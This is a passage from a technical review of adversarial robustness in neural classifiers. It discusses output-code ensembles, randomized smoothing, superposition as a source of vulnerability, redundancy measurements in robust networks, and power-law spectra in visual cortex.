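Tramèr and colleagues lowered this accuracy to under 5%. They suspected gradient masking because the defence kept nearly 40% accuracy even when pixels could change by as much as 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey, so only a failing attack could leave accuracy so high. The cause was a series of numerically unstable calculations after the networks' outputs. Removing them from the attacked copy brought accuracy below 20%, and repeated attacks aimed at each wrong class then lowered it to under 5%.

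Three years later, two defenders of the idea argued that the bits had not been independent enough. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, varied how many bits shared the same early layers and then attacked each version adaptively. They found these accuracies on CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.031:

| Ensemble | Accuracy under the strongest l-infinity attack tried |
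|---|---|
| 16 ordinary networks with the same task | about 0% |
| 16 bits, four sharing each set of early layers | 1.4% |
| 16 bits, two sharing each set | 7.1% |
| 16 bits, no sharing | 26.4% |
| 32 bits, no sharing | 25.0% |
| 64 bits, no sharing | 23.6% |

This is the best evidence in this section that redundancy can help, because the three 16-bit versions have the same number of votes and differ mainly in how much the networks share. When four bits shared layers, successful attacks typically flipped eight bits, the full distance between codewords. With no sharing, they often flipped only about four, just enough to change the result of the vote. Quadrupling the number of bits did not help. Philippon and Gagné attribute this to the questions in the longer codes being less distinct from one another.

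Independent networks also have more parameters in total, but that alone can't explain the result, since the 16 ordinary networks had about as many and scored near zero. The comparison is not fully controlled, however, because Philippon and Gagné trained the output-code networks with a different loss and for more than twice as long. They also tested their defense only with their own attacks, and a stronger one might lower the scores. Even if the scores hold up, 26.4% is well below the 44% that a single adversarially trained network reached in 2018.

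Adversarial training raised the 16-bit ensemble to 41.6% when each network trained on attacks against its own bit. Training on attacks against the whole ensemble gave only 34.2%. Such an attack needs to fool only four of the 16 networks, so the others may learn little from it.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes its votes from one network. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. This voting does not always improve accuracy. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017), 50 votes from a noisy network gave about 8% higher accuracy than a single vote under weak attacks, but lower accuracy under strong ones. Once an attack makes most of the noisy answers wrong, adding votes makes a wrong result more likely.

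In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how large an l2 change such a vote can always withstand. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the network gives the winning answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is above one half. No attack can change the answer if its l2 length is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of the normal curve lies.

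The proof works because an attack shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount without changing their spread. If the noise is much wider than the shift, the distributions of copies before and after the attack mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. A shift of length r then lowers the winning share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R.

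With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. That covers the usual l2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 but not the usual l-infinity limit, which allows an l2 length of up to 1.74. More noise would increase R if p stayed the same, but it also hides the cues and lowers p. Verma and Swami objected that changing a single pixel from black to white would exceed a limit of 0.5. In 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* still described the guaranteed distances as typically smaller than changes people can't see.

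The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. An ordinary classifier needs only one pass through the network, but this one has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, because nobody can test them all. If 1,000 copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives an R of 0.62 for the same σ. If 100,000 copies all agree, R rises to 0.95, so a hundred times more computation increases the largest possible guarantee by only about half.

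Smoothing avoids the problem of shared failures because its guarantee does not assume that the votes fail independently under attack. The protection comes from the network giving the same answer across a wide range of noise, and the repeated votes only measure how consistently it does so. The votes add computation but no units, parameters or cues. The network may still need many cues to recognise an image through heavy noise. For a classifier that pools k equal cues of strength m, the formula gives R = m√k for a typical input, which equals the l2 change the same classifier tolerates without smoothing.

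## Superposition: packing more features than dimensions

Ensembles, output codes and smoothing all add something to a network, whereas superposition fits more features into it than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. If this overlap makes a network easier to fool, then saving dimensions reduces robustness, which is a concrete reason why efficiency and robustness might conflict. But the remedy would be more dimensions or fewer features, and neither requires storing the same information twice.

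### How features interfere

Suppose a layer represents n features in d dimensions. Feature i has a direction v_i of length 1 and an activation a_i, and the layer's activations are the sum

h = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_n v_n.

A later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto v_j. Because v_j · v_j = 1, the readout is

v_j · h = a_j + sum over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i).

The first term is the feature's own activation and the rest is interference. Each overlap v_j · v_i is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is zero when they are at right angles. At most d directions can all be at right angles to each other in d dimensions, so some features must interfere when n is larger than d. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions that can all be almost at right angles grows exponentially with d. They suggest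 that a small network can use this to imitate a much larger one, with some noise.

The noise stays low on natural inputs because most features are inactive most of the time. A photograph of a street doesn't activate features for fish scales or piano keys. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.03. If ten features are active at strength 1, their overlaps with an eleventh have mixed signs and partly cancel, which leaves interference of about 0.1. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general size as √(s/d), where s is the number of active features and d is the number of dimensions. A network can filter out interference this small with a slightly negative bias followed by a ReLU.

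An attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose the layer represents 10,000 features in its 1,000 dimensions, and the attacker slightly changes every feature except a target, each in the direction that raises the target's readout. A change with an l2 length of 0.3 then raises that readout by about 0.95, even though a typical feature changes by only 0.003. A random change of the same length would move the readout by about 0.01. The small effects add up as they do across pixels in a weighted sum, but here they come from features unrelated to the target.

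### Five features in a plane

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon.

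Suppose a classifier reads all five features in the pentagon and picks the one with the largest readout. Feature 1 has a value of 1 and the others are 0. Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72° = 0.31 and non-neighbouring directions by cos 144° = −0.81, so feature 2, a neighbour of feature 1, has a readout of 0.31 although it is inactive. Feature 1 has a readout of 1, so an attacker has to close a gap of 0.69 to make the classifier pick feature 2.

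Raising input i by 1 changes the difference between readout 2 and readout 1 by v_i · (v_2 − v_1). For the five inputs, the changes are −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The best l2 attack changes the inputs in proportion to these values. As a vector, they have length 1.86, so an attack of size 0.69/1.86, or about 0.37, closes the gap.

| Feature | Original input | Original readout | Attacked input | Attacked readout |
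|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.81 | 0.22 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.22 | −0.25 |

The attack changes features 3 and 5 the most, although neither is involved in the choice between 1 and 2. Raising feature 3 helps because its direction is close to feature 2's and far from feature 1's, and lowering feature 5 helps because the reverse is true of its direction. A slightly larger change makes the classifier answer "2", even though feature 1 is still about six times as active as feature 2.

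If the five features had five directions at right angles, the attacker would need a change of 0.71, which brings features 1 and 2 to 0.5 each. At that point the correct answer is itself a tie. A change that flips the classifier's answer also flips the correct one, so this classifier has no adversarial examples. An attacker of the pentagon who left features 3 and 5 alone would also need 0.71, so the whole advantage comes from the unrelated features. (The example allows negative inputs. Without them the attacker could not lower feature 5, and the attack would need a size of 0.47.)

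Moving from two dimensions to five made the classifier robust without duplicating any feature. Keeping only two of the five features, at right angles in the original plane, would also have removed the interference, and that network would look more economical than the pentagon. Superposition therefore supports the second premise, that a robust representation looks inefficient, only if the task needs all five features.

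### Reliable on average and reliable under attack

Superposition can work well in ordinary tests because those tests sample natural inputs. Li and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a layer needs when it stores yes-or-no features along random directions and must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active. They compared two standards, one requiring the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero and the other requiring the probability that all outputs are correct to approach one.

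When active features are extremely rare, keeping the average number of wrong outputs low (the first standard) takes twice as many dimensions as getting every output right on all but rare inputs (the second). This is because the outputs share readouts of the same features, so errors occur together. A rare input can produce many wrong outputs, which raises the average considerably but counts as only one failure under the second standard. Both standards assume random inputs, but an attacker would look for the rare inputs that cause many errors at once.

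A stricter standard requires correct readouts for every combination of s active features. In the worst case, all their overlaps with another feature have the same sign, and the interference is about s/√d instead of the typical √(s/d). With ten active features in 1,000 dimensions, that is 0.32 instead of 0.1. Keeping interference small therefore requires d to be much larger than s² in the worst case, but only much larger than s in the typical case. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), similarly reports that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to read back every combination. This guarantee covers only sparse inputs, so it doesn't apply if an attacker slightly activates all 10,000 features at once.

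### Vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes their small networks vulnerable. They let an attacker change each input by up to a tenth of the inputs' average l2 length, and estimated features per dimension from the size of the network's weights. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. They computed the attacks directly from the weights because gradient attacks worked poorly when the features were very sparse and the ReLUs output zero 99% of the time. This is a form of gradient masking, so a standard attack might have made the networks with the most superposition look safe.

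The pentagon suggests why vulnerability follows this ratio. Each feature's squared overlaps with all five features, including itself, add up to 1 + 2(0.31²) + 2(0.81²) = 2.5, which is five features divided by two dimensions. In general, if n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over d dimensions, the total for each feature is n/d. An l2 change of size ε can then move a readout by up to ε√(n/d), for a squared error of up to ε²n/d.

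"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports that adversarial training reduced superposition, but that eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length, far too large to count as small changes. The researchers were reluctant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, went further and argued that superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, each on data with a different sparsity. Networks trained on sparser data had more superposition and were more vulnerable to a gradient attack with added noise to get around gradient masking. The test inputs also differed in sparsity, but Gorton and Lewis argue that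 this should, if anything, make the networks with more superposition look safer, because fewer of their ReLUs are active.

They then trained a second set of networks adversarially. At the same data sparsity, these networks represented fewer features per dimension than the first set and were more robust. In one pair they examined closely, features in the ordinary network interfered about twice as much on average as in the robust one. An attack on the ordinary network activated many interfering features, while the robust network's activity looked similar with and without an attack.

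Two of Gorton and Lewis's results show that vulnerability depends on more than the number of features per dimension. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict. They conjecture that some arrangements are less vulnerable than others with the same number of features per dimension. In an opposite pair, a feature that is active at 1 pushes its partner's readout to −1. The ReLU sets this to zero, and a small change to the input can't raise the readout above zero. This may explain the dip, although Gorton and Lewis leave the question open.

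### Attacks on compressed classifiers

These toy networks reconstruct their inputs instead of classifying them. Stevinson and colleagues built a classifier whose features and correct answers are all known. Each input holds several pieces of evidence for each class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. The network uses a matrix W to compress the input to fewer numbers than there are classes, then scores each class by projecting the compressed vector onto a direction w_c. Both steps are linear, and the networks reached over 95% accuracy.

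They proved that the best l2 attack from class a towards class b is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_b − w_a).

The claim follows because a change δ in the input changes the gap between the two scores by (w_b − w_a) · Wδ, which equals δ · Wᵀ(w_b − w_a). For a fixed length of δ, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as Wᵀ(w_b − w_a). The attack on the pentagon is an instance of this formula.

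Attacks found by PGD closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. But the formula is also the gradient of the score gap, which PGD follows, so the match would occur in any linear network, with or without superposition. Shi and colleagues likewise note that the attack formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

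Three other experiments test superposition more directly. When the compressed layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attack attempts produced no adversarial examples at any size tested. When Stevinson and colleagues fixed the number of dimensions and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily, although more classes also give the attacker more wrong answers to aim for. When they forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs.

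They also used the classifier to study why an attack on one network often fools another. If two networks arrange their features the same way, apart from a rotation, they have the same best attacks. The data affects how similar the arrangements are. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When the correlations linked all the classes in a circle, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Correlations in the data may be one reason the separately trained networks in an ensemble share so many weaknesses.

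Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, on real images. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores. For each attack, they measured how much each class's score changed and compared these changes with the overlaps between the class directions. For example, an attack that changed the model's classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlations below leave out the original class and the target class, which would have inflated them.

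| Test | Correlation with 1 dimension per 5 classes | Correlation with 1 dimension per class | Clean accuracy with 1 dimension per 5 classes | Clean accuracy with 1 dimension per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 67.1% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 66.3% | 70.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 | 55.5% | 58.8% |

Some of this correlation follows from the setup. With CIFAR-10 and a bottleneck of two dimensions, all ten class scores depend on just two numbers, so an attack that raises one score relative to another almost inevitably moves the rest roughly as the overlaps predict. The correlations therefore show what attacks do to a compressed network, but not that compression makes attacks easier. The evidence for that claim is weaker. Shi and colleagues report that the transformers' adversarial robustness was low and about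 the same at every bottleneck width. Removing the compression at the last layer did not make the networks robust, perhaps because earlier layers still had superposition or because the attacks exploited some other weakness.

Classifiers can be vulnerable without superposition, and Stevinson and colleagues don't claim otherwise. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, an ordinary classifier adds all the cues into a single score. It has no superposition because it doesn't need to recover the individual cues, yet a small change to every cue makes it misclassify inputs.

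Features are also brittle for different reasons in the two models. For Stevinson and colleagues, brittleness depends on how the network stores a feature, so the same feature can be brittle in one network and robust in another. The pentagon is an example, since giving each feature its own dimension removes the brittleness. In the Tsipras model, the brittleness comes from the data, as it does for the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, so changing how the network stores features can't help, even with more dimensions.

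### Measuring superposition in trained networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a trained image classifier, so researchers estimate it, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then use the dictionary's directions as estimates of the features.

Gorton and Lewis trained such autoencoders on ResNet18 image classifiers that other researchers had trained adversarially on ImageNet with l2 limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active dictionary entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, because a layer with fewer features and less overlap between them should be easier to separate into its features.

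Reconstruction error is a weak proxy for superposition, though, because anything that makes the activations simpler will lower it, such as having them vary along fewer directions. Gorton and Lewis wrote that they had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but they didn't test any alternatives. They also had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so the experiment can't show that less superposition made the classifiers robust, since adversarial training could have caused both.

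They also found that attacks activate more dictionary entries. In the last stage of a ResNet18, ordinary images activated 126 entries on average and images attacked with PGD activated 351. A weaker, single-step attack activated only 128. Strong attacks would produce this pattern if they work by activating many interfering features. However, an autoencoder fitted to ordinary activations might need more entries to describe any unfamiliar input.

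*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* proposes that superposition drops because adversarially trained networks stop representing non-robust features and so have fewer features to pack. It tests this in a toy model with 20 dimensions and 100 features, of which 30 are labelled robust in advance and 70 non-robust. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels.

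The perfect match is largely due to the design of the data. The robust features had an amplitude of 6.0 and the non-robust ones 0.2. The attack was limited to a tenth of the average input length, or about 1.3 at a sparsity of 0.8, which is more than six times the largest value a non-robust feature could take. Dobriban and colleagues' rule of ignoring cues weaker than the attack would predict much the same outcome without superposition. The four sparsity levels also came from a range chosen because adversarially trained networks consistently drop more features there.

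A second claim in the same paper is that the features the network dropped interfered more than the ones it kept. But the interference matrix, as written, is WWᵀ, which with 20 dimensions and 100 features is a 20 × 20 matrix comparing hidden units. Comparing features would require the 100 × 100 matrix WᵀW. Unless the formula is a misprint, the paper has no measurement of interference between features.

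In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, the same author (Elimadi, 2026) later looked for the effect in a language model by continuing to train two copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens, one normally and one adversarially. The attacks changed the numbers that represent each token, not the text. Autoencoder error was 2.65% lower for the robust copy, a small but consistent difference. On a task that requires identifying which of two people receives something, the robust copy activated 26% fewer dictionary entries (1,196 compared with 1,612), and both copies were over 99% accurate.

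Elimadi also measured how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections are needed to reproduce its behaviour on this task when the others carry misleading activations. Recovering 95% of the behaviour took 2,000 connections in the robust copy and 16,000 in the ordinary one. Recovering 70% took 1,000 in the robust copy and only 512 in the ordinary one. The 95% result is some evidence against the idea that a robust model spreads the same job over more pathways, though this kind of count could miss a backup that only becomes active when another part fails.

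### When adversarial training adds features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They too use a sparse autoencoder, but they measure how evenly its dictionary entries share the activity instead of how well it reconstructs the layer. If p_i is entry i's share of all activation over many inputs, then

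H = −(sum over i of p_i ln p_i) and F = exp(H).

F is the effective number of features. Four entries with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one entry has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of units, N, gives the measure of superposition, F/N. In a layer with two units, these examples score 2 and 1.3, and any score above 1 means the layer has more effective features than units. In toy models where the researchers knew the true amount of superposition, the measure correlated with it at 0.94.

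In classifiers trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, the effect of adversarial training depended on the number of classes and the width of the network. With two classes, it raised the effective number of features to as much as twice that of an ordinary network. With ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%, mostly in early layers. Increasing the width had the opposite effect to adding classes. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with 8 units lost features on every task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

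In a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and deep layers gained up to four times as many. When Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width, the gain in the deep layers disappeared. They conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has ample capacity for its task and removes them when capacity is scarce.

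This could explain why Gorton and Lewis saw only a reduction. Their toy networks had to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, and their image classifiers had to distinguish 1,000 classes. But the two groups also measured different things. An autoencoder could reconstruct a layer more accurately even as its activity spread over more entries, so both results might hold for the same network. Nobody has applied both measures to the same networks.

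The evidence for the two regimes is uneven. Some networks gained features under moderate adversarial training and lost them under stronger training, and some two-class networks had fewer features than three-class ones. Bereska and colleagues could not explain either pattern. They advise using their measure only to compare networks, because the feature count depends on the autoencoder. They also report results relative to an ordinary network, so a doubled count doesn't necessarily mean a layer has more features than units.

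Still, these results fit better with the view that robustness requires capacity, and that networks with spare capacity use it for more features. Bereska and colleagues describe such networks as adding defensive features. The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that networks become robust simply by reducing superposition.

They also measured the effect of dropout, which forces redundancy among units. It reduced the effective number of features by up to 50%, and narrow networks lost the most. They suggest that each feature has to occupy several units to survive when some are switched off, which leaves less room for other features. Adversarial training increased the number of features in wide networks, so what it adds is probably not just more copies of the same features. The new features might still carry overlapping cues, as the first premise requires, but Bereska and colleagues counted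 the features without checking what information they carry.

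## Redundancy and dimension in robust networks and in visual cortex

Bereska and colleagues counted the features in a network but did not check how much those features overlap. Other researchers have measured overlap among units more directly, by comparing units or by discarding some and testing what the rest can still do. If robustness requires redundancy, robust networks should be more redundant than ordinary ones. The brain should be redundant too, since primate vision is the usual example of robust recognition.

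### Counting similar feature maps

Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional, which means that their layers keep the layout of the picture. Each channel produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that gives its activation at every position in the image. Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, tested whether adversarial training makes a network's maps more alike. They gave three reasons to look for this. Error-correcting codes use redundancy against noise, adversarial training benefits more from a larger network than ordinary training does, and other researchers had suggested that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the limits of current architectures or training methods. For each image and each block of layers, they

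1. kept the active maps, meaning those with at least one activation above a threshold;
2. calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when one map is a scaled copy of the other;
3. grouped maps whose similarity was above 0.95; and
4. counted a map as redundant if its group had any other members.

If ten active maps formed groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, seven of them would be redundant. The effective number of active channels would be five, one per group.

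For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Carletti and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks with l2 limits of up to 4. For ImageNet, they used ResNets of four sizes that others had trained with l2 limits of up to 5. Networks trained against stronger attacks generally had more redundant maps, and the effect was clearest in the larger networks. The average similarity across all pairs of maps, which doesn't depend on the 0.95 threshold, followed the same pattern.

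Carletti and colleagues interpret this as a loss of capacity rather than a defence. They argue that robust networks, with fewer distinct maps, have difficulty representing complex concepts and rely instead on simple cues such as colour. When they replaced each CIFAR-10 photograph with a plain square of its average colour, an ordinary ResNet18 classified 8.0% correctly, slightly worse than guessing, while one trained with an l2 limit of 2 classified 17.6% correctly. They also drew a coloured frame five pixels wide around ImageNet photographs. The frame covered less than 9% of the picture but lowered the robust networks' accuracy more than twice as much as the ordinary networks'. So a network can have many similar units and still depend heavily on a cue that is easy to disturb.

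They also froze the adversarially trained networks and trained a new last layer on clean images. For the CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 2, this raised clean accuracy from 64.4% to 72.2% and lowered robust accuracy from 33.4% to 20.4%. The frozen layers must have contained useful but brittle information that the original last layer had mostly not used. The new layer relied on this information despite the redundancy among the maps.

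Their measure may also overstate the redundancy. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, and cosine similarity does not subtract each map's average. Two maps that vary independently across positions, each with an average five times its standard deviation, would therefore have a cosine similarity of 25/26, or about 0.96, and count as redundant. Carletti and colleagues also found that robust networks have more maps that are active almost everywhere in every image. Such maps could pass the threshold because of their averages alone, so denser activity may explain part of the rise in redundancy.

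### Discarding units at random

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, avoided this problem by measuring what a layer can still do after losing units. They worked mainly with the last layer before the class scores, which in a ResNet50 has 2,048 units. They kept a random subset of the units, trained a new linear classifier on that subset, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the whole layer. Their measure is

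diffused redundancy = 1 − f/N,

where N is the number of units in the layer and f is the smallest number of random units that reaches a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy, on average. If 205 of the 2,048 units are enough to reach 90% of that accuracy, diffused redundancy is 0.9.

The result depends on the task. At the 90% level, an ordinary ResNet50 scored 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and on a set of pet photographs, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on a set of flowers. Units that are spare for one task can therefore be necessary for another. Even within a task, discarding units reduced accuracy mostly in a few classes.

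Nanda and colleagues compared this network with a ResNet50 trained adversarially on ImageNet with an l2 limit of 3. On all four tasks, the robust network could lose far more units before its accuracy dropped. They also measured how similarly two sets of units arrange the same images, on a scale from 0 to 1. A random tenth of the robust network's units scored above 0.9 against the full layer. Two random tenths scored about 0.8 against each other, while the ordinary network needed two random fifths to reach that score.

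Vision transformers trained without adversarial examples had more diffused redundancy when their training data came from a larger version of ImageNet. Networks with a narrow last layer had less, and one with eight units in that layer needed nearly all of them. Dropout, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.8, and a penalty on correlations between units each had almost no effect. Nanda and colleagues suspect that diffused redundancy is unavoidable in any layer that is wide enough.

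They tested the surviving units only on clean images. In coding theory terms, discarding a unit is an erasure, whereas an attack causes errors, often in many units at once. A layer that repeated a single useful signal 2,048 times would score nearly as high as possible, but an attacker could reverse every copy by changing that one signal.

### What comparisons between networks leave out

Ismalej and colleagues measured how far attacks move a network's activations, which is related to robustness but does not measure redundancy. They adversarially trained 45 of their 48 small networks. Those trained against the l-infinity attack lost the least accuracy to that attack but had the least stable activations. At the largest attack size, on average only 30% of attacked digits still had their clean version among the ten nearest clean images in a three-dimensional map of these networks' activations.

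Much of this conflict between accuracy and internal stability comes from differences in the attacks' strength. The l-infinity attack scaled the gradient so that only its largest entry reached the limit, which left most pixel changes below it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), another single-step attack, changed every pixel by the full amount. At the same nominal limit, an ordinary network lost 5.5 points of accuracy to the first attack and 23.2 to the second. Under the largest FGSM attack, the ordinary networks lost 86 points, the l-infinity networks 72 and the FGSM-trained networks 33. Activations also changed most in the ordinary networks and least in the FGSM-trained ones, so accuracy and stability ranked the networks the same way when all of them faced the same strong attack.

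All of these comparisons are correlational. Adversarial training changes a network's features, clean accuracy and density of activity at the same time, and any of these changes could make units more alike without contributing to robustness. A direct test would merge the most similar maps in a robust network and then attack it again. If robust accuracy stayed the same, the copies were unnecessary for robustness. Nanda and colleagues removed units without attacking the reduced network, and Carletti and colleagues only counted similar maps.

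### Redundant and compressed at once

Units that vary together give a layer few independent directions of variation. If n units have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the participation ratio is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

For a layer of 2,048 units, this gives:

| Correlation between each pair of units | Effective dimension |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,048 |
| 0.05 | 335 |
| 0.1 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 11 |
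| 1 | 1 |

Even mild correlations between units sharply reduce a layer's effective dimension, so a layer can be both redundant and compressed. If robust networks do have more correlated units, that supports the second premise when efficiency means using few units, but counts against it when efficiency means using few dimensions.

Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that redundancy and low dimension go together. They trained classifiers on k random units from a layer and on its top k principal components, the directions along which the layer's activations vary most. Once k exceeded about a fifth of the layer, the two kinds of classifier did about equally well, while classifiers trained on the k directions with the least variation did much worse. A random subset of units can replace the whole layer because the information useful for these tasks lies mainly in the directions of greatest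 variation, and most units carry some of that information.

If activations in robust layers vary along fewer directions, that could also explain why autoencoders reconstruct them more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. This inference would be easy to check by comparing autoencoder error in layers with the same effective dimension.

These results are harder to reconcile with the extra features that Bereska and colleagues found in the deep layers of a robust ResNet-18. Many features can share a few dimensions, so a layer could gain features while losing dimensions. But the features would then interfere with each other more, which should make the network easier to attack.

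### Efficient coding

In neuroscience, an efficient code is often one with many dimensions. In 1959 Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons recode their input to remove redundancy, an idea now called the efficient coding hypothesis. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so neurons that each encoded the brightness of one point would mostly carry the same information. Neurons that encode differences in brightness can convey more with the same activity. In the ideal code the neurons are uncorrelated, as in the first row of the table above.

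*Manipulating Dropout Reveals an Optimal Balance of Efficiency and Robustness*, an anonymous conference submission, contrasts this with distributed coding, in which many neurons share each piece of information, so their activity is correlated and has fewer dimensions. Such a code can represent fewer things but should depend less on any one neuron. This resembles the argument from economy, except that the redundancy is among neurons rather than cues.

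Barlow revised the hypothesis in *Redundancy Reduction Revisited* (2001), writing that he had put too much weight on compression and on saving neurons, but had been right that redundancy matters. On this view, the brain should learn which things occur together in its input and use this redundancy to infer what the animal cannot see directly. Someone who sees whiskers and a tail behind a bush can infer a cat because those cues usually come with the rest of the animal. The revised hypothesis fits the first premise better than the 1959 version does, although Barlow was concerned with inference under uncertainty, not deliberate attack.

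### The 1/n spectrum

In 2019 Carsen Stringer and colleagues measured where mouse visual cortex falls between these two kinds of code. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stringer's team recorded about 10,000 neurons while mice viewed large sets of images, including 2,800 from ImageNet. They ranked the principal components of the activity by variance. For natural images, the variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n, so the hundredth had about a tenth of the variance of the tenth.

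A 1/n code has few dimensions by one measure and many by another. Suppose there are 10,000 components whose variances follow one of three rules exactly:

| Variance of component n | Participation ratio | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all n | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Proportional to 1/n | 58 | about 3,760 |
| Proportional to 1/n² | 2.5 | 6 |

The participation ratio depends mostly on the largest components, while the 90% count also reflects the long tail of small ones. Calling the dimension of robust codes "low" or "high" therefore means little without specifying the measure.

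Stringer and colleagues also proved a limit on how slowly the variances can fall. If the inputs vary along d dimensions and the variance of component n is proportional to n^(−α), then α must be greater than 1 + 2/d for the code to be smooth, meaning that a very small change in the image always causes a correspondingly small change in the response.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Let the input be a single angle, and let component n of the response be a wave that completes n cycles as the angle goes once around. Faster waves have steeper slopes. A wave with variance n^(−α) has an average squared slope of n² · n^(−α), so the squared sensitivity of the whole response is

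1^(2−α) + 2^(2−α) + 3^(2−α) + …

With α = 4, the sum levels off at about 1.64 as components are added. With α = 2, every term is 1, so the sum equals the number of components. The sum stays finite only if α is greater than 3, which is 1 + 2/d for one input dimension (d = 1). With more input dimensions, many waves share each frequency, so component n has a frequency of only about n^(1/d), and the same calculation gives a threshold of 1 + 2/d.

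Photographs vary in many ways, so their limit is only slightly above 1, and the mouse's exponent of about 1 is close to the slowest decay that a smooth code allows. If the variances fell more slowly, fine details would have so much influence that two nearly identical images could produce very different responses. Stringer and colleagues suggested that the brain balances robustness against the ability to represent fine detail. *The fractal brain*, a review, likewise places the mouse's code between an efficient code without redundancy and a robust, partly redundant one. The theorem applies to infinitely many neurons and to average sensitivity, but an attacker looks for the most sensitive direction, where the code can be much more sensitive than average.

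Similar spectra appear in other species. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* (Kong, Margalit and colleagues, 2022) found an exponent close to 1 in the primary visual cortex of macaques, although its data came from only 166 neurons. In brain scans of eight people, the dropout study estimated an average exponent of 1.13 for the area that responds to objects. These results are hard to reconcile with the theory, described in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, that each stage of visual processing reduces the number of dimensions until only the few that guide behaviour remain.

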